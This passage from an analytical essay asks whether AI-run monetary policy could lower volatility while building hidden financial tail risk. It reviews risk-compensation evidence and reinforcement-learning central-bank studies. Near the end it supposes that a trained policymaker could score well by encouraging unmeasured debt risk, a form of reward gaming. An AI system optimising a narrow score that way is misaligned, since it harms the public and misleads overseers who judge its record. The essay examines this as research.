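| 10 quarters | −0.3 points |
| 12 quarters | −0.2 points |

Easy conditions make a very bad outcome less likely over the next year but more likely over two to three years. Each figure covers the whole period from today, so the ten-quarter figure includes the good early quarters and probably understates how bad the later ones are.

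The reversal is much sharper when credit is also growing fast. In such booms, which make up 8% of the sample, growth-at-risk starts at about −0.5% and falls below −2% about two years out. The chance of negative growth rises from almost nothing to nearly 20%, compared with about 9% when conditions are equally easy without a credit boom. In return, the middle forecast is only about half a point higher in the near term, and that gain disappears after the first year.

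These figures come closer than anything else in the long record to measuring hidden tail risk directly. A government that published growth-at-risk only for the year ahead would report excellent numbers during a credit boom, even as the numbers for two years ahead were getting worse. This suggests that an AI system judged on the next four quarters would have a reason to keep financial conditions easy. But the risk does show up in forecasts that look two years ahead, and extending a forecast that far takes little extra work.

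The pattern depends partly on the 2008 crisis. When Adrian and colleagues left it out, easy conditions combined with fast credit growth still led to greater risk later, but the effect of easy conditions was weaker.

### Does the calm cause the crisis?

Calm and debt could rise together because something else drives both, most obviously deregulation. Jensen and colleagues attribute the rise in borrowing limits to deregulation, and their model does not rely on people becoming careless during calm periods. In the model, easier credit raises volatility until people can borrow about 75% of the value of their assets, and lowers it beyond that point. The debt then produces both the smooth expansions and the deep recessions. They also cite Popov (2014), who found that growth became especially lopsided in countries that had opened up their financial markets.

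If this explanation is complete, the argument about AI reverses cause and effect, and an AI system that steadied the economy without loosening credit would not repeat what happened after 1984. In Danielsson and colleagues' data, calm came before excess credit, which counts against this explanation. But a wave of optimism about the future could produce the same order, because share prices respond to news within minutes while credit takes years to respond.

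Adrian and colleagues considered a similar objection, that financial markets and output respond to the same shocks and markets respond sooner. They answered that a shared shock should not do more harm when credit has been growing fast, but easy financial conditions did do more harm then. This addresses the objection about timing, but a wave of optimism could still cause easy conditions, fast credit growth and then a bust.

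Adrian and colleagues' better evidence uses news about individual large banks. If one big bank makes a bad loan, the average riskiness of the country's banks rises for a reason that has little to do with the wider economy. They replaced their index with these changes in bank risk for nine countries since 1999 and found the same reversal, with easy conditions followed by lower risk at first and higher risk later. In the published version, Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2022) present this as evidence that easy conditions cause the later risk. But the period is short, and 2008 dominates it. Adrian and colleagues also warn in the 2018 version that the estimates don't show what would happen if policymakers set out to change financial conditions.

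That warning matters most for AI, because none of these datasets separates calm due to policy from calm due to luck. For the United States, Adrian and colleagues found the same trade-off after allowing for monetary policy, so interest rates alone don't explain the pattern. But this doesn't show whether calm that comes from better policy is more or less dangerous than other calm.

People who credit the calm to a skilled policymaker have a reason to expect it to last, and may borrow more than if they credited it to luck. But if the policy shrinks the rare shocks too, their extra borrowing need not make a crisis worse. The type of policy also matters, since share prices became calmer even under the tight post-war rules, when banking crises were very rare.

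## Do people take more risk when they are protected?

We can't isolate the effect of calm in the long historical record because other things were changing too. Studies of protection can sometimes isolate its effect, because a safety law takes effect on a known date or an experimenter decides who gets the safer equipment. On the roads, people's extra risk-taking usually cancels some or none of the added safety, and rarely all of it. Banks seem to respond more strongly, because other people bear part of their losses and a cautious bank can lose business to one that takes more risk.

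Suppose a family builds a bigger house behind a new flood levee. Floods are rarer now, so the house may be a better investment than before. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer is called risk compensation, and it can be sensible. The family may also expect the government to pay for any damage, which is moral hazard. Or it may underestimate the danger because it has never seen a flood, which is misjudgment. Charging the family the full cost of its flood risk would remove the moral hazard, but a family that underestimates the danger would think the price unfair.

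### Drivers, taxis and cyclists

From the mid-1960s, the United States required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) used data from the years before the rules to project later deaths, allowing for income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman argued that drivers took more risks because they were better protected.

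Others who repeated the analysis mostly found a smaller response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

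Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if more pedestrians die after a seat-belt law, drivers may have become careless. But belt use and pedestrian deaths can also rise together because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* addresses this problem with data on all American states from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them passed such laws at different times.

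In a simple comparison, 1% more seat belt use was associated with 0.16% more deaths outside cars. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, more belt use was associated with fewer of these deaths. When they counted only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, they found no significant effect on deaths outside cars. The laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by 11 points where they could not. Each extra point saved about 136 lives a year.

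In one version of their analysis, though, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% after states passed the stricter kind of law, and they couldn't explain why. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, and the increase was no longer significant. They found that stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5–9%. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in most versions of the analysis after states moved from the weaker law to the stricter one.

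Even studies that find risk compensation usually find that most of the benefit remains. Evans and Graham (1991) estimated that belt laws cut deaths inside cars by about 8% and raised pedestrian deaths by about 9% in states with weaker enforcement. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and about 5,000 outside them. Applying the estimates to those totals gives about 2,800 lives saved a year and at most about 450 lost, roughly a sixth as many.

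The pedestrian test can miss riskier driving, though, because a driver who speeds on an empty motorway endangers no pedestrians. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. Riskier driving that harms only people in cars could explain part of the difference, or the government's estimate may have been too high.

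Drivers seem to compensate more for better brakes, which they can feel working every day. Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. According to the abstract of *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

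Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reports in a review that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns and had more near-collisions. In Oslo, taxis with these brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8, which is 15 metres closer at 90 km/h.

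American data are less clear. The *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, puts the net effect of anti-lock brakes on fatal crashes close to zero. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%. Non-fatal crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, as Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) reported. Run-off-road crashes could rise without drivers becoming reckless, because someone who can still steer while braking hard can also steer off the road. When NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, it found no significant difference in how they drove.

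Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some compensation but had relied on national or state totals. Using data on individual drivers, they found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. Full offset like this is the exception in this literature.

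Cyclists show the least response to protection. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks. Three had mixed results and two supported it. Most of the 18 only compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, so their results may reflect careful people choosing to wear helmets. Three Norwegian studies give better evidence because they measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and none of them supported the idea.

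Both supportive studies came from one British laboratory. In one, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon, where a helmet offered no protection. The result is odd and a weak basis for predicting what people do in traffic.

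### When the danger is rare

Road accidents happen separately. Some 40,000 Americans died in traffic in a typical year of Cohen and Einav's data, but no year had a single disaster involving most drivers. Road studies can therefore measure whether safety measures save lives on average, but not whether they make a rare disaster worse.

Flood protection can reduce average losses while making the worst losses larger. Suppose a river floods one year in ten and destroys half of the property beside it, which is worth 100, for an average loss of 5 a year. A levee then cuts flooding to one year in a hundred. With no new building, the average loss falls to 0.5. If people build until the property behind the levee is worth 500, the average loss is 2.5, still half of what it was before the levee. Road researchers would call this partial compensation, because the new building offsets 44% of the reduction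 in average loss. But a flood that gets through now destroys 250, five times as much as before.

The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that flood defences encourage building on flood plains. When the US Army Corps of Engineers planned new levees for New Orleans after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, it expected 79% of the project's benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible (Burby 2006). Katrina broke through the defences in 2005 and flooded about 80% of the city. Around St. Louis, Pinter (2005) counted 28,000 new homes on land that the Mississippi floods had covered in 1993.

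These cases don't prove that levees cause the construction, since governments also protect places that they expect to grow. But American rules do make the danger easier to forget. Most people with a mortgage in a mapped flood zone must buy flood insurance, but the requirement doesn't apply behind a levee rated for the one-in-a-hundred-year flood. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood larger than that is 26%.

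The Netherlands shows that heavy building behind flood defences can be reasonable. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the Dutch set a standard of no more than one flood in 10,000 years for their most crowded coast. Millions of people live there below sea level, and the sea has not broken through since. The Dutch strengthened the defences as the value of what they protected grew. An AI policymaker would likewise need to strengthen protection against both rare and ordinary shocks as debts grew.

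People may also underestimate rare dangers they have never experienced. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average (−3.2). Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled. Others had to learn the odds by drawing from two computerised decks as often as they liked, and 72% gambled. People typically drew only about 15 cards in all, and someone who draws seven or eight cards from the risky deck has nearly an even chance of never seeing the loss.

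Wulff and colleagues (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices from experiments like this one. They found that too little sampling was the main cause of the gap, but a gap remained even when people had seen a representative sample. Unlike the people with the decks, investors can read about past crises, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect. But Malmendier and Nagel (2011) found that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks, and that early experiences still had an effect decades later.

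People in the deck experiment gave too little weight, or none, to a loss they had not drawn, whereas the learning lenders in Minsky's world weighed the quiet record correctly against what they already knew. A generation that had known only an AI-managed economy would have the longest run of draws without a loss, and would have to rely on the accounts of people who remembered an earlier economy.

### Deposit insurance

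Bank depositors can withdraw their money at any time, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank. Deposit insurance stops this by promising to repay depositors if the bank fails. It also removes their reason to care what the bank does with their money.

Suppose a bank has 5 of its owners' money and 95 of deposits, and owes depositors 96.9 after a year, including 2% interest. A safe loan returns 104 for certain, which leaves the owners with 7.1. A risky loan returns 108 nine times in ten and 50 otherwise, an average of only 102.2. If the deposits are insured, the owners average 0.9 × (108 − 96.9), or about 10, from the risky loan, so they choose it despite its lower average return. Uninsured depositors who understood the risk would demand a promised repayment of 102.1, so that they still received 96.9 on average. The owners would then average 5.3 from the risky loan and would choose the safe one.

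Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) tested whether real banks behave this way, using about 4,000 listed banks in 96 countries. Before the 2008 crisis, banks in countries with generous deposit insurance took more risk, and their banking systems were more fragile. During the crisis, banks in countries with deposit insurance were less risky and their systems more stable. Over the whole period, the harm in good times outweighed the help in bad times, but good supervision reduced the harm.

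This evidence is mixed on hidden tail risk. Insurance encouraged risk-taking in calm years but helped when the crisis came. Seeing both effects requires comparing countries in good years and in the crisis. The countries also differed in ways other than their insurance, so it is hard to be sure of either effect.

In the early twentieth century, before national deposit insurance existed, eight American states insured deposits at some of their banks, so protected and unprotected banks competed directly. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) found that depositors moved money from uninsured banks to insured ones, which took more risk and lent heavily while wartime farm prices were high. When prices fell, the insured systems collapsed with especially large losses. Depositors had monitored the uninsured banks closely, but their caution didn't stop the boom because the money went to insured banks instead.

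### When everyone expects a rescue

Deposit insurance is a promise made in advance. A central bank can also end up protecting banks without promising anything, if so many are in trouble that letting them fail would do too much damage. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models this.

Their central bank helps mainly by cutting interest rates, which lowers the cost of borrowing for every bank. It can't save one bank that way without distorting the whole economy. Suppose there are 20 banks, each failure costs the economy 1, and cutting rates costs 10 no matter how many banks need rescuing. The central bank would let five troubled banks fail, but it would cut rates to save fifteen.

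Suppose a careful bank earns 9% on its equity every year. A bold bank, which relies on short-term loans, earns 12% in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, it loses all its equity without a rescue and breaks even with one. If the other banks are careful, nobody will rescue a bold bank, and it averages 0.8%. If the other banks are bold, a rescue will come, and it averages 10.8%. Each bank therefore earns more on average by doing what the others do. An economy can settle with every bank careful or with every bank bold, even if all the bankers act sensibly.

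The central bank can't solve this problem by promising never to rescue anyone, because banks know it would do better to break the promise once fifteen of them were failing. An AI system might help, because its designers could fix the rule in advance, but banks would know that the government could still overrule it in a crisis. A system that chose the least damaging action each time would rescue the fifteen banks, and its consistency would make the rescue easier to count on. Rescue facilities that lend automatically when AI-driven markets seize up would give a similar assurance.

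The model is theoretical, but option prices are consistent with it. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) compared the cost of insuring against a crash in each American bank's shares with the cost of insuring against a crash in the financial sector as a whole. The gap between the two quadrupled during the 2007–2009 crisis because insurance on the whole sector was surprisingly cheap. They argue that investors expected the government to prevent a collapse of the sector but not necessarily of any single bank. Such a policy would make it safer for a bank to fail alongside others than alone.

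### The Fed put

Investors use the term "Fed put" for the wider belief that the US central bank will cushion falls in the share market. A put option pays its owner when a price falls below some level, so the Fed put is a kind of free insurance on shares. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2021) examined whether the Fed put exists and found that, since the mid-1990s, falls in share prices between the Federal Reserve's scheduled meetings have predicted cuts in interest rates.

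Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen also searched the records of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings for mentions of the share market. Policymakers worried mainly that people who lost wealth would spend less, and to a lesser degree treated falling shares as a sign of a weaker economy. The researchers found little evidence that the Federal Reserve cut rates by more than the worsening outlook justified. Officials knew that reacting to falling shares could encourage risk-taking, but this didn't seem to affect their decisions much.

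The study shows that the central bank responds to falling share prices, but not that investors take more risk as a result. Such protection can exist without anyone intending it. An AI system told only to steady output would learn that share prices predict spending, and would react to them. If it reacted more consistently than a committee does, investors would notice the pattern sooner.

Lending records provide better evidence of how policy changes risk-taking. Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2014) used a register of loan applications to Spanish banks between 2002 and 2008, when Spanish conditions had little influence on the euro area's interest rates. They compared how different banks handled applications from the same firm in the same month, which separates a bank's choices from the firm's own prospects.

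When the short-term interest rate fell, banks with little equity accepted more applications from risky firms than banks with plenty of equity did. They also lent these firms more and asked for less collateral, and the loans were more likely to default later. Lower long-term rates had no such effect. Bank owners with little of their own money at stake have less to lose, so the pattern looks like moral hazard. But this is evidence about low interest rates, and low rates and economic calm don't always occur together.

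### Which cases resemble an economy steadied by AI?

Hedlund, an injury researcher, describes risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" extra safety by taking more risk. According to Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid's summary, he expects this when people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour and nobody stops them. The evidence from finance suggests that it also matters who pays for a failure and how often failures occur.

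| Case | Is the safety easy to notice? | Who pays for a failure? | Does competition punish caution? | How often do failures teach a lesson? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Somewhat | Mostly the driver | Little | Often | Small or none |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Yes | Driver and taxi firm | Somewhat, since faster trips earn more | Often | Accidents did not fall |
| Building behind levees | Yes | Partly insurers and taxpayers | Somewhat | Once in decades | More property at risk |
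| Insured banks | Yes | Partly the insurer | Strongly | Once in decades | More risk in good times |
| Households under AI-managed stability (inferred) | Yes, through steady jobs | Mostly the household | When bidding for houses | Once in decades | Unknown |
| Banks under AI-managed stability (inferred) | Yes, in market prices | Partly creditors and taxpayers | Strongly | Once in decades | Unknown |

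Banks under AI-managed stability look most like insured banks and least like drivers wearing seat belts. Competition may affect risk-taking even more than who bears the losses. Formula One drivers risk their own lives, yet *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of the sport, reports that they became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, changes in safety left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A driver who didn't use the extra safety to race more aggressively would have lost races. A cautious bank would likewise fall behind its bolder rivals in every quiet year, and its shareholders might lose patience before a crisis showed that its caution was justified.

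Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for equipment that prevents accidents, such as better brakes, than for equipment that makes accidents less harmful, such as airbags. Drivers feel the brakes on every trip but may never see the airbag. Preventing recessions is more like improving the brakes, since people would notice the effect every year in their wages and profits. They would notice it even more if the government advertised its AI system's record.

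It is harder to say whether households would take more risk in a stable economy. A family that borrows too much can lose its home, so, like a driver with a seat belt, it still has a strong reason to be careful. But families also compete for houses. If one couple borrows four times its income and another borrows six, the second usually gets the house, and the next couple must borrow more to have a chance. Lenders limit how much each couple can borrow, so how much extra risk households could take would depend largely on how banks responded to the stability.

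## What have AI policymakers learned to stabilise, and what do they leave out?

AI policymakers exist only in simulated economies, where they have learned to keep inflation and output closer to target than standard formulas do. The improvement over those formulas ranges from about half to almost nothing, depending mostly on how researchers build the simulated economy. The experiments give some evidence that AI could lower volatility. They can't show whether banks and households would respond by raising their leverage, because none of the simulated economies contains private debt that can grow during calm years.

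### How a system learns to set interest rates

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The system is given no description of how the economy works. Each simulated quarter, it observes a few figures, usually inflation and the output gap (the distance of output from its sustainable level), and sets an interest rate. The simulated economy combines that rate with random shocks to produce the next quarter's inflation and output. The system's reward is higher when both are near their targets, and it adjusts its rule for setting rates so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely.

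Germany's Bundesbank published one of the earliest studies of this kind, *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021). Hinterlang and Tänzer trained their system to minimise a loss equal to half the squared distance of inflation from 2%, plus half the squared output gap. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below its sustainable level, the loss is 0.5 × 1² + 0.5 × 2², or 2.5. During training, they also added ten times the squared deviation whenever inflation or output was more than 2 points off target, to drive the system away from very bad states.

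Hinterlang and Tänzer simulated the economy with two equations fitted to American data from the third quarter of 1987 to the second quarter of 2007. One predicts the output gap from the previous quarter's output gap and inflation and from the last two interest rates. The other predicts inflation from current and past output gaps, past inflation and the last interest rate. They fitted both equations twice, once with straight-line relations and once with small neural networks, which can represent curved ones. The neural networks fitted the data about 25% better.

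### How much steadier do the simulated economies become?

To test the rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the same twenty years with the same shocks, replacing the Federal Reserve's decisions with each rule's.

| Policy | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| What the Federal Reserve actually did | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor's original rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
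| Best linear rule from reinforcement learning | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best nonlinear rule from reinforcement learning | Not tried | 1.04 |

The study's two trained nonlinear rules cut the loss by 45.5% and 43.5% compared with the actual record, hence its headline figure of "over 43%". Because the loss squares each miss, a 45.5% lower loss means the typical miss shrinks by only about a quarter. Nearly all the improvement is in output. The typical output gap falls from 1.7 points to 1.2, while inflation's typical distance from target barely changes.

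The gain also depends heavily on the simulated economy. In the linear one, the best rule beats the Federal Reserve by only 6%. In the neural-network one, Taylor's rule does almost four times as badly as the Federal Reserve did, although central banks have used it as a sensible benchmark for thirty years. One reason is that higher interest rates raise inflation in that economy when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer call this surprising and suggest that it reflects the 1990s, when cheaper computers helped lower inflation while output was recovering. A system trained in this economy will exploit the relation whether or not it would hold again.

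The learned rules also differ a lot from each other. When the economy is exactly on target, with 2% inflation and a zero output gap, Taylor's rule gives an interest rate of 4%. The simplest rule from the linear economy gives 6.2%, and the simplest linear rule from the neural-network economy gives 3.6%, even though both economies were fitted to the same twenty years of data.

Hinterlang and Tänzer also tested their linear rules in 11 other economic models, some of which include banks or housing credit. The best-performing rule from the neural-network economy, which also reacts to the previous quarter's figures, cut the average variance of inflation and output by about 19% compared with Taylor's rule. But the simplest rule from that economy, which was the best linear rule in the replay, did 11% worse than Taylor's. Hinterlang and Tänzer could not run the nonlinear rules in these models, so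 the 43% gain has not been tested this way.

The study comes closest to finance in the 11 models, but Hinterlang and Tänzer compared only variances, which would not distinguish Economy A from the crisis-prone Economy B.

*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) used a richer model economy and a longer record, from 1969 to 2024. People in the model expect inflation to stay near 2% while it is at or below target, but when it rises above target, they start to expect it to stay high. Interest rates can't fall below zero, and the loss also penalises abrupt changes in the interest rate. The table shows the trained system's loss relative to that of Taylor's rule, which is set to 1.00.

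| Simulated economy | Loss of the trained system |
|---|---|
| Inflation expectations follow a straight line | 1.00 |
| Best fit to American data | 0.89 |
| Expectations lose touch with the target more strongly | 0.51 |
| FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's own large model (early test) | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, Taylor's rule had an advantage over the system because only the rule used the exact natural interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. No central bank knows that rate exactly. When Flak added realistic measurement errors to Taylor's rule, the rule's loss in the best-fit economy rose to 1.17, which put the system 24% ahead.

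The system did not make everything steadier, though. In the best-fit economy, inflation was typically 2.8 points from target, compared with 2.6 under Taylor's rule. The system still did better overall because its output gaps were smaller and it changed interest rates less. In FRB/US, it brought inflation closer to target, but unemployment strayed further.

Stanford researchers Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) found smaller gains. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* compares nine learning methods in one model economy fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025. The simplest method did best. It sorts the state of the economy into 1,512 boxes and keeps a score in each box for lowering the interest rate by half a point, holding it, or raising it by half a point. After every quarter it updates the score of the choice it made, and it gradually comes to favour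 the highest-scoring choice.

This method's average loss was 11.3, compared with 12.4 for Taylor's rule, but results varied so much between simulated runs that the gap could be chance. A deep neural network only matched Taylor's rule, and most of the other methods did no better. Never changing the interest rate was only 4% worse than Taylor's rule, which suggests that interest rates have little effect in this simulated economy and that it is a poor test of policy.

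The three studies moderately support the claim that AI policy would lower volatility. The AI systems did best in economies with strong nonlinearities, such as thresholds, which formulas like the Taylor rule can't follow. If the real economy has them, the gain could be large. In the linear economies and in FRB/US, the gain was between zero and about 10%.

### Debt is not one of the variables

The simulated economies in all three studies leave out private debt. American households owed far more relative to their income in 2006 than in 1993. Hinterlang and Tänzer's simplest rules use only inflation and the output gap, so they would have set the same interest rate in both years if those two figures had been the same. A fall in house prices would not have affected their simulated economy in either year.

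Their training data make this omission harder to notice. The twenty years fall almost entirely within the Great Moderation and end just before the first signs of the financial crisis in the summer of 2007. Hinterlang and Tänzer stopped there because the Federal Reserve later began to buy assets on a large scale, a tool their system did not have. They write that their rules suit "normal" times. They also ended each practice run as soon as inflation and the output gap were both within 0.3 points of target. That is a reasonable way to teach a system to reach its targets, but it meant the system never practised a long calm spell, though in an economy without debt such a spell would have taught it nothing about leverage.

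Wang and colleagues included the 2008 crisis in their data, but their method removes its most important feature by assuming that shocks follow a bell curve and that the economy responds to them in proportion. Fitting a bell curve to a record that contains a crisis makes the curve wider but leaves its tails thin. An economist who fitted one to many centuries of Economy B would get something very close to Economy A. The assumption of a proportional response matters as much. It means that a shock twice as large does exactly twice the damage, so forced sales, in which each loss sets off another, can't occur.

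Wang and colleagues write that their comparison doesn't measure resilience to "structural breaks, policy-induced feedback loops, or rare macroeconomic events". Flak's economy also has bell-curve shocks, but it isn't linear, so inflation can run out of control. Under one cautious version of Taylor's rule, and with the strongest loss of trust in the target, 34% of runs ended in an inflationary or deflationary spiral. Flak's economy can't produce large disasters that don't involve prices.

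An AI policymaker that ignores debt might still restrain some booms. Given the figures available at the time, Flak's system would have set higher interest rates than the Federal Reserve did throughout the 2000s, and much higher ones in the late 1990s, because output looked too far above its sustainable level. That might have slowed borrowing. In Hinterlang and Tänzer's replay, several learned rules also raised rates earlier than the Federal Reserve did after 2003. But one of their two nonlinear rules cut the rate to zero between 2002 and 2003, when the Federal Reserve stopped at 1%. Whether such a policymaker restrained debt would depend on how output and inflation happened to move.

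The clearest case where the missing variable could matter is how Flak's system behaves when the interest rate is near zero. When output falls well below its sustainable level, the system quickly cuts the rate to zero and keeps it there until output has recovered. If the rate is already zero and output is 2% below its sustainable level, the system does not raise the rate until inflation reaches about 6%. In the simulated economy, the only harm from this delay is higher inflation.

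A real economy would probably have other costs. Economists at the ECB write that monetary policy "itself influences funding costs, leverage decisions, and risk-taking" in finance. In Boissay and colleagues' model, interest rates that stay low for years make a later crisis more likely. Silicon Valley Bank bought large amounts of long-term bonds while rates were near zero. We can only infer that Flak's system would cause similar trouble, but nothing in its training would teach it to avoid this.

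### The Lucas critique

Even a simulator that includes debt could mislead an AI policymaker if its borrowers follow fixed equations. The Lucas critique applies here, because the system learns from relations that held under the old policy, and its own success may change them. Suppose a shock lowers output by 1% when banks have a leverage of 10, and by 2% when they have a leverage of 20. If steadier policy leads banks to double their leverage from 10 to 20, the system will keep preparing for a 1% fall when the same shock would now cause a 2% fall.

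Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that the critique applies to their replay but think the effect is small. They argue that the Federal Reserve was already steering inflation towards an implicit target in those years, so their formula changes the details of policy but not its whole character, and that people may be slow to adjust their expectations. This is a fair defence of a slightly different formula, but it is less convincing when the gain is so large. Lenders who set their leverage by volatility respond to how steady the economy is, whichever formula is used. If the typical miss really shrank by a quarter, they would have a reason to change their behaviour, and the larger the gain, the more plausible it is that they would.

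In most of the 11 other models, households and firms understand the policy and adapt to it, so the critique is much weaker there. But Hinterlang and Tänzer report results for inflation, output and interest rates in those models, not for borrowing.

Flak deliberately leaves the critique for later work because that "simplifies the problem considerably". People in the modelled economy respond to the policymaker's record in one way, by expecting more inflation when it is above target, but a good record doesn't lead them to borrow more.

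*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England study, kept the central bank's rule fixed and trained the household instead. The household knows what it likes but not how the economy works, and it learns how much to spend, save and work. The model economy can settle either at the inflation target or in a low-inflation trap, and the household could learn to adapt to outcomes that simpler theories of learning rule out as unstable. However, learning was slow and the household didn't always stay with a good solution, so the researchers had to decide when to stop the training.

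Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, likewise simulated people who learn, and found that they change their strategies when the money supply starts to grow faster. A fixed simulator leaves out this behaviour.

Neither study can test the volatility paradox. Chen and colleagues model everyone as a single household, which has no private lender to borrow from, so total leverage can't rise. Flak has tried combining the two kinds of learning by letting simulated households update their inflation forecasts while the policymaker trains. The next step in studying hidden tail risk would be to let simulated banks choose their leverage in the same way.

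### A fund that sold crash insurance

A policymaker that trains only on calm years could also earn a high score by creating a danger that the score doesn't measure. The finance professor Andrew Lo illustrated how this works with an imaginary hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), he argued that standard risk measures miss many of the risks hedge funds take.

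The fund's strategy, which needs no skill, is to sell put options on the American share market, in effect insurance against a crash. In most months it keeps the buyers' premiums and uses the money to sell more options. In a blog post, *Econbrowser on Hedge Fund Risk* (2009), the economist James Hamilton reports that $100 million in the fund in 1992 would have become $2.7 billion by 1999, without a single losing year. The same money in ordinary shares would have become $367 million. But the fund is leveraged, and Hamilton explains that a large enough fall in the market eventually wipes out all its capital.

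Rajan's fund managers hid their risks to look better than their rivals, but a learning system can build up hidden risk without any such motive. Training keeps whatever scores best. If two policies produce equally good results in most years but one is slightly calmer because it encourages debt, training will select that one, even if the debt makes a crisis much worse, as long as no crisis occurs in the simulator. Applying Lo's example to economic policy in this way is an inference, and no experiment has shown an AI policymaker doing it.

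More training doesn't solve the problem. In one test, Flak's system trained on 10 million simulated quarters, or 2.5 million years. An investor who watched Lo's fund for that long would certainly see it fail, but the simulated data will include crises only if the equations that generate it can produce them.

Hinterlang and Tänzer's best rule lowers the loss they measure by 0.87 a quarter compared with the Federal Reserve's record. Suppose a crisis holds output 5% below its sustainable level for three years. The loss in each of those twelve quarters would be 12.5 instead of about 1, so the crisis would add about 138 in total, as much as the rule removes in 40 years. One extra crisis of this size every 40 years in the calmer economy would cancel the entire gain. A replay of twenty years without a crisis couldn't reveal such a small change in how often crises happen.

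The comparison with Lo's fund fails if stabilising the economy doesn't raise the risk of a crash. The fund is dangerous because it has agreed to bear the loss from a crash, and interest-rate policy involves no such agreement. A system that learned to steady output in Boissay and colleagues' model would also reduce the tail risk, but in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model it would not eliminate the forced sales.

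### Could designers add what is missing?

Researchers using reinforcement learning can include debt, crises and heavy penalties for disasters. The main reason to use the method is that it handles nonlinear relationships and thresholds well. There is also some direct evidence that a learning system will guard against a rare disaster if the simulator contains one.

In an early version of Flak's economy, a large fall in demand could start a deflationary spiral, in which prices keep falling and the policymaker can't cut interest rates below zero to stop them. The system learned to keep inflation above its target in ordinary times to leave more room for cuts. This worsened its everyday performance but protected against the spiral, which is what a critic of AI policymakers would want. Flak considered the policy unrealistic and, because inflation had fallen little after 2008, changed the economy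 so that it would stay stable at a zero interest rate. The change was reasonable, but it removed the spiral that the system had learned to guard against.

Penalties for very bad outcomes also already exist. Hinterlang and Tänzer's extra training penalty raises the total penalty for a quarter with output 5% below its sustainable level from 12.5 to 262.5. A system trained with this penalty in an economy with financial crises would have a strong incentive to prevent them.

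*European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning* (Khundadze and Semmler, 2025) is the closest published work, and it adds public debt. It divides the euro area into North and South and gives one system control of the interest rate and both regions' budgets. The system's loss function includes the distance of government debt from a target, along with inflation, output and the interest rate. Debt tends to drift back to its target when economic growth exceeds the interest rate on it, and away from the target otherwise. The system matched or outperformed an established planning method. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it also coped better when shocks hit the two regions differently.

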